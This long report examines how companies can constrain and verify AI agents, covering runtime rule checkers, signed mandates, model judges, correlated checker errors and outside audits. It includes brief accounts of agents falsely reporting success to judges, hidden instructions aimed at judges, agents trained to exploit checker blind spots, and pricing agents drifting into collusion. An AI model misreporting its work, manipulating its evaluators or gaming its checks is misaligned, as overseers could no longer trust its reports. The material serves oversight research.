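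Their tests measured how well agents did their tasks and did not count violations, but one comparison suggests that enforcing the order of steps can improve an agent's work as well as constrain it. They gave a model the same workflow once as text in its prompt, with nothing enforcing it, and once as steps that the harness enforced. On questions about AI research papers, the model scored 33.8% with the text alone and 43.7% with enforcement. On a chemistry test, the scores were 77.8% and 83.3%, a difference of only five answers out of 90.

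AgentSPEX also lets an author attach conditions that must hold before and after each step, in a form that proof software can check. So far this has been shown only in a worked example on extracting citations from papers. The 23 people surveyed generally found AgentSPEX files easier to read than an equivalent in LangGraph, a popular programming framework, but most would choose LangGraph for a complex workflow. Fixed steps suit a routine reorder, but they remove some of what makes an agent useful for tasks like negotiation, where nobody can list the steps in advance.

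### Checking each action

A check at each action can use facts that did not exist when someone designed the workflow, such as yesterday's change to the limit. AgentSpec runs checks during execution by intercepting the agent's program before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested it in three settings, using rules they wrote by hand from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks. In the first, they gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions. The agent refused many of them and tried to run 422 programs, of which the rules flagged 333. Another 58 programs came from two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw being tested. Without those, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Most of the 31 misses were in one category, side channels, in which a program leaks secrets through indirect clues such as timing.

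The researchers then inspected the 333 flagged programs as a user would, and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one warning in six was therefore a false alarm, and a company would need staff to handle these.

In the second setting, an agent controlling a robot received instructions such as filling a mug with water and pouring it onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out some of the hazardous tasks in nine of the ten categories, including 79% of those in one category. With rules, it carried out none. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%, a loss of about one in 13 of those it completed without them. In the third setting, the rules kept a self-driving system within the law in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken the law.

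Rajagopalan and Rao add a second source of rules. In their policy language, MAPL, a policy has a set of allowed resources $R$, a set of denied resources $D$ and a set of constraints $C$, such as spending caps. The caller's policy states what it intends to do, and the resource it calls has a policy of its own. The agent gets only what both permit:

$$P_{\text{eff}} = P_{\text{intent}} \cap P_{\text{resource}}$$

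$$R = R_1 \cap R_2, \qquad D = D_1 \cup D_2, \qquad C = \text{the stricter of } C_1 \text{ and } C_2$$

If the manager allows orders up to $20,000 but the company's ordering system accepts no more than $12,000 from any agent, the effective cap is $12,000. Rajagopalan and Rao prove that adding a policy can narrow an agent's permissions but never widen them, so a second rule from another department can limit the damage when a manager enters the wrong figure, but it can't help when a rule is too strict.

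MAPL can also require steps to happen in a certain order. A service can require signed proof that an earlier step was completed, such as proof that a dataset was anonymised before an agent exports it. Rajagopalan and Rao call these proofs attestations, although they cover completed steps and not the software that ran. A purchase rule could require the same kind of proof that the agent had just read its limit.

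They tested the system on 174 cases, and it blocked every attack without blocking anything legitimate. The cases repeat 11 attack patterns, in 18 variants, across different agent frameworks, so they contain far fewer than 174 distinct attacks. Rajagopalan works for MACAW, a security company. The mathematical guarantee holds only if nobody can break the cryptography, the central services storing identities and policies can be trusted, and the checking code works and agents can't go around it.

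### Checking against what the user signed

A service outside the company can't see the company's rules, so it needs something it can verify itself, such as a signed mandate. This is a list of constraints that the principal signs when delegating the job. The agent presents it with each order. The service uses the signature to confirm that nobody has altered the list, then checks the order against the constraints.

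Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies this idea to purchases. A person authorises an agent to pay within stated limits, and the authorisation accompanies the payment. Yossif notes that AP2's vocabulary covers amounts, payees and payment instruments, so it can't express limits on other actions, such as exporting data or changing a system's settings.

Yossif's draft requires a general version to give the same verdict on the same action and mandate, whoever checks them, and to give the agent no part in the decision. The draft also separates hard constraints, which an agent may never cross, from escalating constraints, which send the decision back to the principal. The procurement mandate might set a hard limit of $10,000 and send any order above $8,000 to the manager. If the escalation point is too low, the manager ends up approving everything, and if it is too high, only the hard limit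 offers protection.

A signature shows what the manager approved on the day of signing. If the manager signed a mandate for $20,000 and later cut the limit, the old mandate would still have a valid signature, and a service that checked only the signature would accept the $15,000 order. One risk Yossif lists is that an agent may reuse a mandate for something the principal has since had reason to forbid. The mandate therefore needs a short expiry or a way to withdraw it, and the service, which is responsible for the freshness clause here, has to check for a withdrawal just before it commits the order.

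Yossif's draft defines no mechanism and contains no tests. The other four systems do have test results, which differ a good deal in kind.

| System | Test | Violations caught | Useful work lost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flandre and colleagues' checker (before the run) | 48 workflow designs and 168 variants | Every planted fault | No false alarms on 24 sound designs | None during the run |
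| AgentSPEX (before the run) | Seven benchmarks of task performance | Not measured | Scores rose with enforced steps | Not measured |
| AgentSpec (each action) | Risky code, robot and driving tasks | 91% of risky code, all robot hazards, all eight driving cases | Safe robot tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26% | Under 3 milliseconds to evaluate the conditions |
| Authenticated Workflows (each action) | 174 attack cases | All | No false positives in those cases | Under 1 millisecond, or 150–500 more if a model helps to judge |

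Each system's designers ran its tests, and they knew what their rules could express when they chose the cases. An outside team that tested with its own attacks and a normal week's office work might get worse results. Delay seems to be the smallest problem. The agents in the AgentSpec tests took 10 to 25 seconds per run, so a few milliseconds of checking make little difference, but a rule that requires a person's input adds however long that person takes to respond.

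### What halting a run can and cannot achieve

The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the theoretical limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He proved that a monitor that watches the steps of a run as they happen, and can respond only by halting the run, can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens. Its defining feature is that a violation occurs at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ a run, $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps and $\rho$ any continuation. Then $P$ is a safety property if

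$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \rho:\; \sigma_{\le i}\,\rho \notin P$$

In words, every unacceptable run reaches a point from which no continuation is acceptable.

A monitor's decision to halt a run after $i$ steps depends only on those steps, so it would also halt every other run that begins with them. If any of those runs would have turned out acceptable, halting it is a mistake. The monitor therefore avoids mistakes only if it halts when no run with that beginning can be acceptable, which is exactly the condition the formula expresses.

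A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the company gets its servers. However long the agent has negotiated without buying, it might still buy tomorrow, so no step proves that it has failed, and halting it would guarantee failure. A deadline, such as Friday evening, makes the failure detectable, but halting the agent then still doesn't get the company its servers.

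All three clauses of the procurement rule are safety properties, because each bad purchase is bad as soon as the agent commits to it. An agent that never buys anything also satisfies all three. Similarly, a monitor that switched the robot off at the start of its tests would have scored zero hazards in every category, as AgentSpec did. AgentSpec differs from that monitor because it still let the robot complete 54.26% of safe tasks, so a report of violations stopped means little without a figure for useful work.

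Real systems can do more than halt. In the driving tests, one AgentSpec rule increases the following distance when a vehicle is within 10 metres, and the car keeps driving. Such a response can help produce a good outcome if someone knew the right response beforehand. But no predefined response will find suitable servers at a fair price, and someone has to examine the result to learn whether the agent found them.

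### When the written intent is wrong

Everything so far assumes that someone has written the right rule. Rajagopalan and Rao leave that job to their customers, who supply the policy that the system enforces. Critics of the approach think writing the rule is the hard part, because people seldom know everything they want in advance and often write it down badly.

The first difficulty is what Reid and colleagues call the "specification-execution gap" between what a principal meant by an instruction and how an agent interprets it while working. In one of their hypothetical examples, one company's pricing agent raises its price by a dollar, another company's agent matches it, and both learn to continue. Each increase is within the rules, so a check on single actions would pass every one, yet together they amount to price-fixing that neither company ordered. A rule could forbid this pattern only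 if someone had anticipated it.

Someone also has to write these rules. Rajagopalan and Rao estimate that a company with $M$ users and $N$ resources needs about $\log M + N$ policies in MAPL, compared with $M \times N$ rules in older systems, because teams inherit rules from departments and departments inherit them from the company. That estimate looks optimistic because $\log M$ is the number of levels in the organisation chart, which is how many policies apply to one employee. If each team writes its own policy, the total grows with the number of teams.

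A company might instead ask a language model to turn its existing guidelines into rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tried this with OpenAI's o1. They gave the model a description of the agent and its tools, along with three sample rules. For the coding and robot agents, they also gave it a tenth of the risky cases as examples. They tested the rules it wrote on the cases it had not seen.

For the coding agent, o1's rules caught 87.26% of the risky cases. For driving, where o1 had only the text of the traffic laws to work from, its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight. The robot result is unclear because *AgentSpec* describes its 95.56% figure in two ways. In one place it is precision, the share of blocked tasks that were dangerous, and in another it is the share of dangerous tasks that the rules blocked. The second description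 is the definition of recall, which the paper separately reports as 70.96%. If the recall figure is right, the rules missed about 29% of the dangerous tasks.

The errors went in both directions. Some rules were too narrow:

- After seeing examples of sensitive system files, o1 wrote a rule that protected the files in the examples and missed similar ones.
- A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane.
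- A rule about what may go on a stove failed to recognise that a kettle full of wine was unsafe to heat.

Other rules were too broad. Given the guideline "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, so the houseplants weren't watered. o1's rule against collisions made the car stop suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule made it slow down, follow or overtake.

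o1 dates from 2024, and current models would probably write better rules. They would not remove the problem, because some of the errors began with the request. The pouring guideline doesn't state which liquids are dangerous or where, so any model has to guess. Company policies are full of similar wording, such as "reasonable expenses" or "preferred suppliers", and two firms may read the same term differently. Robots, code and traffic law are also some way from purchasing, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well a model would translate a procurement manual.

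### Asking, testing and narrowing

Supporters of written intent have three main replies. One is that the agent can ask for missing information. In Reid and colleagues' improved version of the Sydney booking, the chatbot has to fill in a form that includes the departure airport and cabin class. It leaves both fields empty, so the booking agent asks for them before it books anything.

The form works because its designer knew that a booking needs an airport. It can't prompt a question about something the designer overlooked, and it can't detect a wrong entry, such as a limit of $20,000 that should have been $10,000. Questions also use up people's attention. When one warning in six is a false alarm, a user may start approving warnings without reading them.

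Another reply is to test a rule on examples before relying on it, as programmers test code. The examples need to include actions the rule should allow. One attempt to water a houseplant would have exposed the ban on pouring. For the server purchase, a manager might try four cases:

- A $9,000 order from an approved supplier should go through.
- A $9,000 order from an unknown supplier should not.
- A $15,000 order after the limit drops to $10,000 should not.
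- The manager has to decide about a second $6,000 order on the same day.

To decide the last case, the manager has to choose whether the limit applies to each order or to the total, because "up to $10,000" doesn't specify. Examples can settle such points before any money is spent, but they should differ from the ones the rule's author worked from. o1's rule on sensitive files would have passed a test on the files o1 had already seen.

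The remaining reply is to apply written intent only where the vocabulary is small and settled. A payment has an amount, a payee and a method, so a few fields capture most of what a person wants to restrict. In the AgentSpec tests, 12 rules covered 250 hazardous robot tasks, and a single rule about pouring covered 96 of them. But used this way, the approach offers little for open-ended work, where the principal's intent is hardest to write down and an agent has the most freedom to interpret it.

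Even in a narrow field some rules will be missing, so a designer has to choose what happens when none applies. Yossif would have the system fail closed, treating an action as forbidden unless a check confirms that it is within the mandate. In MAPL, a missing policy adds no restriction, and the agent is subject only to whatever other policies exist. Failing closed causes more interruptions than this permissive default but lets fewer actions through unchecked. For the server purchase, an unnecessary question takes a few minutes of the manager's time, while an unauthorised order could cost thousands of dollars, which favours blocking. For an agent that sorts incoming mail into folders, the permissive default may be better because anyone can undo a mistake.

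## The case for independent checkers of the result

A policy check can stop an agent from overspending, but it doesn't test whether the servers the agent bought are any good. Supporters of independent checkers would put most of the effort into examining the result. They argue that people can often recognise a good result even when they couldn't list in advance every action that might lead to one.

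Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can check the answer, 89 × 97, in a few seconds. Purchasing can work the same way. A manager would struggle to write rules for everything that might happen in a negotiation, but can easily compare the final order with a short list of requirements, such as four servers, enough memory and a total under $10,000.

Some results are as hard to check as they were to produce. If an agent reports that no supplier offers a lower price, a checker has to repeat the search to confirm it. Independent checking therefore works best on tasks designed to produce results that are easy to check.

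### Splitting a task until each part has a check

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes "contract-first decomposition", a rule that a person or agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify its outcome precisely. If the outcome would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator splits the task, and keeps splitting the parts until each one matches a check that someone can run, such as an automated test or a formal proof. *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating platforms for service agents, concludes from this that planners must decide in advance how they will demonstrate completion.

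The server purchase might split like this:

| Part | Output | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | A list of specifications | The manager confirms the list |
| Quotes | Three written offers | A program matches each offer to a signed message from the supplier |
| Selection | The cheapest offer that meets the list | A program repeats the comparison |
| Order | A confirmed order | A program compares the marketplace's entry with the chosen offer and the current limit |
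| Delivery | Servers in the rack | A program reads their serial numbers and memory |

Tomašev and colleagues connect these checks to payment. A program holds the money and releases it once the work passes. Where checks are less certain, the agent doing the work puts up a deposit, and the result stands unless the delegator challenges it within a set period. A panel of people or other agents settles any dispute. If the agent hires a subcontractor, it must check the subcontractor's work and send the delegator signed evidence of that check.

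*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes a framework but does not test it on real work. One difficulty is that splitting a subjective task, such as the paper's example of designing a compelling logo, may never produce parts that capture what matters. A program can check a logo's file format, dimensions and colours, but a logo that passes all three checks can still be dull. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such tasks usually need a person's judgement and several rounds of feedback.

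A result can also be wrong as a whole even when each part passes its own check. A flight that lands on Tuesday morning and a hotel room booked from Monday might each pass, so someone still has to check the whole trip.

Checks cost money too. Tomašev and colleagues expect that checking small enough tasks will cost more than the tasks are worth. They also warn that competing agents may skip expensive checks to lower their prices. They would make some checks compulsory for work such as financial transactions.

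### Tests of the final state

The simplest checker is usually a program that inspects the state of the world after the agent finishes. For the server purchase, it could query the marketplace for an order with the right items and price. The agent's claims can't affect the check because the program never reads them.

A test like this can miss harm done along the way. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, notes that tests of the final state ignore how the agent got there. The agent might place the order perfectly but also send the company's budget to two suppliers. AppWorld, an earlier benchmark that *DelegateEval* describes, partly addresses this by checking for unintended changes as well as completion, but it can find such changes only in the applications whose state it can read.

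Tests also reject good work. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared the official tests of several web-agent benchmarks with the judgement of human experts. The tests approved only 55.9% of the runs that the experts judged successful (recall), and 83.8% of the runs the tests approved were successful (precision). In one case, a user asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The agent named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the test, which accepted only the park's name, rejected the answer.

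Errors like these can change which agent looks better. On one benchmark, the tests ranked a Qwen agent (29.5% success) above a GPT-4o agent (25.6%), but the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher, at 42.3% to 33.3%.

OpenAI found a similar fault in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that gives agents real software bugs and runs tests on their fixes. In an audit published in February 2026, it examined 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI had chosen problems that models often failed, so the percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but these roughly 82 faulty problems alone make up about 16% of it. Engineers had already reviewed this benchmark for quality, so a company's own hastily written tests could easily be worse.

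### Proof checkers

A proof checker is a program that confirms that each step of a formal argument follows from the steps before it. This check is mechanical even when finding the proof took great ingenuity, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies this to agents. A client and a provider sign a formal contract, and a third party they both trust runs a program called the Airlock. Before each call to a tool or service, the agent must prove that the call complies with the contract. The Airlock can check the proof without knowing how the agent reasoned, so the guarantee holds even if the agent is malicious. The system can also hold the client's payment until the agent proves that the work is complete, then release it without further approval from the client.

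A proof shows only that the work satisfies the contract as written, so the contract still has to be right. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests reviewed templates for recurring business such as payments and bookings. A proof that the servers arrived would also depend on someone's delivery report, which could be false.

*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (2026), a paper about robots, generates the agent's instructions and the evaluator's tests from the same formulas. This prevents the evaluator from scoring a different job than the one the agent was given, but an error in a formula affects both the agent and the evaluator.

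### Model judges

Many results can't be checked with a simple test or formal contract, so a company may instead use a model judge, a language model that reads the request and the trace of the agent's steps and decides whether the agent succeeded. Researchers measure a judge's accuracy by comparing its verdicts with human labels.

*AgentRewardBench* was the first large comparison of judges for web agents. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by agents built on four models. On a subset that two experts labelled separately, they agreed about success 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision. The best, based on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a recall of 83.1%, so about three in ten of the runs it approved had failed.

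Some judges accepted the agent's own account of what it had done. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and approved the run. In another run, a user asked an agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put the box in the shopping cart, but the judge recorded a purchase.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a similar study on phones. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs across 68 Android apps, with two to four students labelling each run. Pairs of labellers agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The most accurate judge used Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots. It had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 96.3%.

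Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHorizon*, made the failures harder to spot. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one on a computer. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so competent work appeared under the wrong request. This produced 1,373 items, 850 of them failures, with a median length of 121 steps. On the hardest 528 items, the best judge, GPT-5.5 working through a coding tool that let it search the recording, rejected 90.0% of the failures but approved only 71.8% of the valid runs.

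| Checker | Work checked | Precision | Recall | Failed runs approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official tests in *AgentRewardBench* | Web tasks | 83.8% | 55.9% | Not reported |
| Best judge in *AgentRewardBench* | Web tasks | 69.8% | 83.1% | Not reported |
| Best judge in Wang and colleagues' study | Phone tasks | 87.6% | 96.3% | About 15% |
| Best judge in *AgentHorizon* | Hardest computer tasks | About 84% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

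The "about" figures follow from the rates and sample sizes that the researchers published.

Precision depends on how often the agents succeed, because a judge makes more false approvals when it sees more failures. The 2025 and 2026 precision figures therefore don't by themselves show that judges improved greatly. In the phone study, 53% of runs succeeded. In *AgentRewardBench*, most of the agents whose rates appear in the paper succeeded in fewer than four runs in ten. If the best phone judge kept the same error rates but only a quarter of the runs succeeded, its precision would fall from 87.6% to about 68%, slightly below the best result from 2025. The share of failed runs that a judge approves is a better guide for a company, because it doesn't depend on the agent's success rate in the same way.

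### Better judges and what they overlook

Researchers disagree about how to improve judges. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes its verifier's performance to careful design. The verifier agreed with humans as often as humans agreed with each other, and its rate of false approvals was close to zero, compared with at least 45% and 22% for two older judges. The older judges improved only modestly when given the same model as the verifier.

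Wang and colleagues found less benefit from elaborate designs. Their simple judge was the best or within 1.2 percentage points of the best with each of the five models they tried. Once they excluded the two weakest designs, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of design. The two studies tested different designs on different tasks, so both could be right. But the near-zero figure comes from the verifier's own developers, and a buyer would want someone else to replicate it.

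Giving a checker more evidence doesn't reliably help either. In *AgentHorizon*, letting GPT-5.5 search the recording with tools raised its average accuracy on valid and failed runs from 68.6% to 80.9%. A similar change lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's accuracy from 77.6% to 70.4%. In the phone study, 16 clear screenshots worked better than 192 blurry ones.

Judges are still weak at detecting harmful side effects. *AgentRewardBench* asked judges whether an agent had taken unnecessary actions that could cause harm. When a judge based on the small model GPT-4o mini flagged such actions, it was wrong about 13 times in 14. The judges in *AgentHorizon* were much newer, but they still identified harmful side effects less reliably than any other type of failure. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a run that completed a project update but posted it to a channel for all staff.

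A judge that reads an agent's output can also be manipulated, which Tomašev and colleagues list as a security threat. A dishonest agent could hide instructions to the judge in its work, just as a supplier could hide instructions to the agent in a PDF.

### Checking claims against documents

The US standards agency NIST is developing a narrower kind of model judge, which it calls an evaluation probe. A probe takes a factual claim from an agent's output and compares it with a collection of documents that people have chosen as trustworthy. Suppose the procurement agent reports that a server meets an energy standard and cites the manufacturer's data sheet. NIST's demonstration probes would ask three questions:

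- Faithfulness: does the data sheet support the claim?
- Completeness: did the agent leave out an important qualification, such as that only one configuration meets the standard?
- Sufficiency: is a manufacturer's data sheet strong enough evidence, or does the claim need an independent test?

Each probe follows a written rubric and returns a verdict with its reasons. The verdicts go into an audit trail that accompanies the agent's report. A developer can run the probes while the agent works, to give it immediate feedback, or afterwards. NIST built an open-source research tool to try out the probes. The tool searches a collection of documents, writes a report with citations and runs the probes on every citation.

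The documents give a probe evidence besides the agent's account, which should help it avoid believing false claims, as a judge sometimes does. But the probe is still a language model and can misread a document. The documents may also be out of date, and data sheets can't show whether an agent placed an order. NIST describes the work as early research, and its project page gives no accuracy figures, so nobody can yet compare the probes with the judges in the table.

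### What a miss rate means in practice

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss an error, or it can raise a false alarm about a correct run. Let $e$ be the share of runs in which the agent is wrong, $m$ the share of those errors that the checker misses, and $f$ the share of correct runs that it flags by mistake. Then

$$\text{undetected errors} = e\,m, \qquad \text{mistaken share of flags} = \frac{(1-e)f}{(1-e)f + e(1-m)}$$

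Suppose the agent is wrong in 10% of runs and the checker misses 10% of those errors. Undetected errors then make up 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of all runs. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent, it might miss 60% of the errors, and undetected errors would rise to 6% of all runs. The table shows both cases for 1,000 runs, assuming false alarms on 5% of correct runs.

| Per 1,000 runs | Miss rate 10% | Miss rate 60% |
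|---|---|---|
| Errors by the agent | 100 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 90 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 10 | 60 |
| False alarms | 45 | 45 |
| Total flags | 135 | 85 |
| Mistaken share of flags | 33% | 53% |

Even the better checker is wrong about a third of its flags, because correct runs greatly outnumber errors.

The worse checker also produces fewer flags, 85 instead of 135. A manager who saw only that drop might conclude that the agent had improved.

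Measured error rates can give a worse result. On the hardest items in *AgentHorizon*, the best judge missed 10% of failures and wrongly rejected 28.2% of valid runs. If an agent failed 10% of the time, a judge with those error rates would flag about 344 of every 1,000 runs, and 74% of those flags would be mistaken. Everyday work should be easier than items chosen for their difficulty, so a company would probably see fewer false alarms.

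### How independent is a second checker?

A natural response to a 10% miss rate is to add another checker. If the second checker also misses 10% of errors, and its misses have nothing to do with those of the first, only 1% of errors get past both. In general,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

The last term is the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first has missed. If it is 60% instead of 10%, 6% of errors get past both checkers. For the agent that errs in 10% of runs, that means six undetected errors per 1,000 runs, compared with one if the checkers were independent.

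In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of conventional software fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran them on a million test cases. Each version was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One likely reason is that some cases are hard for everyone, even when people work separately.

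Language models have more in common than those programmers did, since many learn from similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and it was also higher between more accurate models. A company that replaces its judge with a stronger model may therefore get one that makes fewer mistakes but shares more of them with a strong agent.

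*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It found that model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Its measure of similarity also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer.

Both measures come mainly from multiple-choice questions, which differ from judging an agent's work. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to the right one than others, so good models may choose them for sensible reasons. The phone study offers more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues ran five existing judging methods on GPT-5-mini and counted the runs that at least four of them got wrong. They found 48, whereas independent errors at the methods' measured rates would have produced about three. Five methods that use the same model therefore don't amount to five independent checkers.

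Changing the model helped less than one might hope. With Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, the same methods produced 78 such runs. The GPT judges erred mostly by rejecting good work, and the Qwen judges by approving bad work. But nearly all the Qwen judges also approved 17 of the 18 failed runs that nearly all the GPT judges had approved. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, about three would have overlapped. Wang and colleagues think the shared cases may be ambiguous, in which case some of the human labels are debatable. Adding the Qwen judges to the GPT judges would have caught almost none of these failures.

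*AgentHorizon* can't show how much a judge's blind spots overlap with an agent's, because people recorded all of its runs. A judge that checks an agent built on the same model might have a higher miss rate than the 10% measured there. The 60% in the calculation above is only an illustration, and a company would have to measure the rate for its own agent and checker.

### Different methods and different information

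Supporters of independent checkers accept that a second model is weak protection but argue that a checker can differ in more than its model. One option is to combine a test of the final state with a judge that reads the trace. The test isn't affected by an agent's false claims, and the judge can detect an email that the test doesn't check for. Their mistakes should overlap less than those of two judges.

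Combined checkers can reject more correct runs than either would alone. If a run must pass both a test and a judge, and each wrongly rejects a different 5% of correct runs, then 10% of correct runs fail. Using different methods also doesn't protect against an error in the specification they share.

Another option is to give the checker information that the agent didn't supply. A judge given only the agent's screenshots can't check what happened off screen. *AJ-Bench* (2026) evaluates judges that use tools to inspect the environment. For the server purchase, such a judge could read the current limit in the company's access system and look up the order in the marketplace instead of relying on the agent's trace. It would catch the outdated limit even if it used the same model as the agent, because the error came from old information, not poor reasoning.

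Wang and colleagues also recommend this kind of active checking. GPT and Qwen judges approved failed runs because the final screen looked right, without verifying the answer. But an active judge needs permission to read the relevant systems, and a supplier may not grant it. The judge's access should be read-only, because a judge that could change those systems would itself need checking.

### Calibrating against human labels

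A company can estimate how often its checker is wrong by having people label a sample of runs and comparing their labels with the checker's verdicts. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised phone agents, did this with 100 runs. Its model judge agreed with the human labels on 97.0% of tasks. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after adjusting for chance, was 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.

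That is a good result with some limits. With 100 runs, the true agreement could plausibly be between about 91% and 99%. Only one person labelled each run, so the study can't show how often two people would have disagreed. Repeating the evaluation with a second model gave consistent results, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a framework for testing agents that use tools and images, has a stronger design for such a study. Three experts each labelled the same 100 runs without seeing the judge's verdicts. They received the same information as the judge, so any disagreement came from reading the evidence differently. The drawback is that people and judge will make the same error if the evidence itself is incomplete. A company that wants to know whether its checker gets enough evidence should let some of its labellers gather more than the checker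 has, for example by asking the supplier what it received.

The number of failures in the sample matters more than the total number of runs. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time, 100 random runs contain about ten errors. A checker that misses one of the ten has a measured miss rate of 10%, but the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 10%, a company would need about 30 errors with no misses, which means labelling roughly 300 runs. In *AgentHorizon*, reviewing a failed item took 15 minutes on average. At that speed, 300 runs would take 75 hours.

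A company can reduce this work by planting errors, much as *AgentHorizon* did when it swapped the recordings. Thirty planted errors would take under eight hours to review. However, the person planting them may not think of the mistakes that the agent actually makes.

The measured rate also applies only to the agent and the tasks in the sample. It can change when the company updates the agent, and especially when a developer uses the checker's verdicts to train it. Wang and colleagues trained a small phone agent four times, changing only the checker that rewarded it. With the benchmark's built-in tests, which matched human labels 94.6% of the time, the agent succeeded on 54.6% of easy tasks. With a judge that was 92.2% accurate, it succeeded on 45.4%, and with two other judges, each 88.8% accurate, it succeeded on 42.6% and 39.9%. The built-in tests had an advantage because they also measured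 the final results.

An agent that is rewarded whenever a checker approves its work is rewarded even when the checker is wrong, so it may learn to produce the errors the checker misses. After training, the checker's earlier miss rate is no longer reliable, and the company needs either new human labels or a checker that was not used in training.

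## The case for outside auditors, shared testing and legal duties

A company that labels 300 runs learns how often its checker misses errors. But it has no general duty to do the labelling or to tell its customers the result. Supporters of outside scrutiny expect most companies to skip such work unless a customer, an insurer or a law requires it. They also argue that a company can't test some workflows alone, because other firms own part of them.

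### Why companies may not check on their own

Checking costs money, and a missed error often hurts someone other than the company that would have paid for the check. Reid and colleagues point out that when pricing agents drift into price-fixing, the sellers gain and their customers pay more. A seller that monitored its own agent for collusion would spend money to lower its profits. Something similar has already happened with simpler software. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the stations adopted pricing algorithms.

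A company that configures its agents to leave some of a shared resource for others loses out to competitors that don't. Reid and colleagues therefore want the rules of the shared marketplace to impose these controls on every participant.

Companies also have little reason to disclose failures, since a firm that reports its mistakes looks worse than a competitor that says nothing. Public incident databases mostly contain failures that were already public. They rarely include the failures that companies catch internally, which Reid and colleagues consider the most useful for governance. The many empty safety fields in the AI Agent Index fit this explanation but don't prove it, because a developer may have other reasons to keep test results private.

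Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) are more hopeful about voluntary disclosure. They propose "model deployment cards", regular reports in which AI developers would give figures from real use, such as how often agents cheat on tasks or try to escape their controls. Developers could make some figures public and share others only with auditors or regulators. Hadfield and colleagues argue that developers already have most of the data, and that once one company publishes a card, people will expect the others to follow. They leave room for legislation later. A company still couldn't tell from a developer's overall figures whether its own procurement agent works, and somebody would have to check that the figures were right.

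### What an assessor would examine

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation* lists in detail what an assessor needs. The company (AIUC) wrote it for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC sells certification and insurance for AI agents, so it would profit from more assessments, but other people can judge the list on its merits.

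The assessor first establishes what the system includes: the model and its version, the prompts, tools, permissions and memory, any other agents, and the points where a person must approve an action. AIUC argues that an assessment of the model alone "cannot establish whether this configured deployment is appropriately controlled". The same model might run one agent that can only draft orders and another that can pay for them.

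AIUC gives the example of an agent that might issue a refund without authority. The assessor inspects the settings that restrict the agent's tools and the size of its transactions, reads the records of its tool calls, and then tries to make it exceed its authority. The final report lists the faults, the fixes and the results of retesting. The company that uses the agent, not the assessor, then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

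An assessor could examine the server purchase along similar lines.

| What the assessor examines | A test for the procurement agent |
|---|---|
| Records | Pick 50 orders from the marketplace and look for each one in the company's log, with the limit in force at the time |
| Rules | Lower the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation and see whether the policy check blocks a $15,000 order |
| Checker error rates | Plant 30 bad orders and count how many the checker approves |
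| Human controls | Put a bad order in the manager's approval queue on a busy day, and ask staff to stop the agent |

Putting a bad order in a busy queue tests the reviewer as well as the software. Reid and colleagues suggest testing reviewers on known errors twice, once with plenty of time and once under their normal workload. If reviewers catch 27 of 30 errors in the first test and 15 in the second, they know what to look for but have too much to review. In another test, reviewers use the logs of a finished workflow to work out what happened and where someone could have stepped in. The assessor records how long they take and which handoffs between agents they miss.

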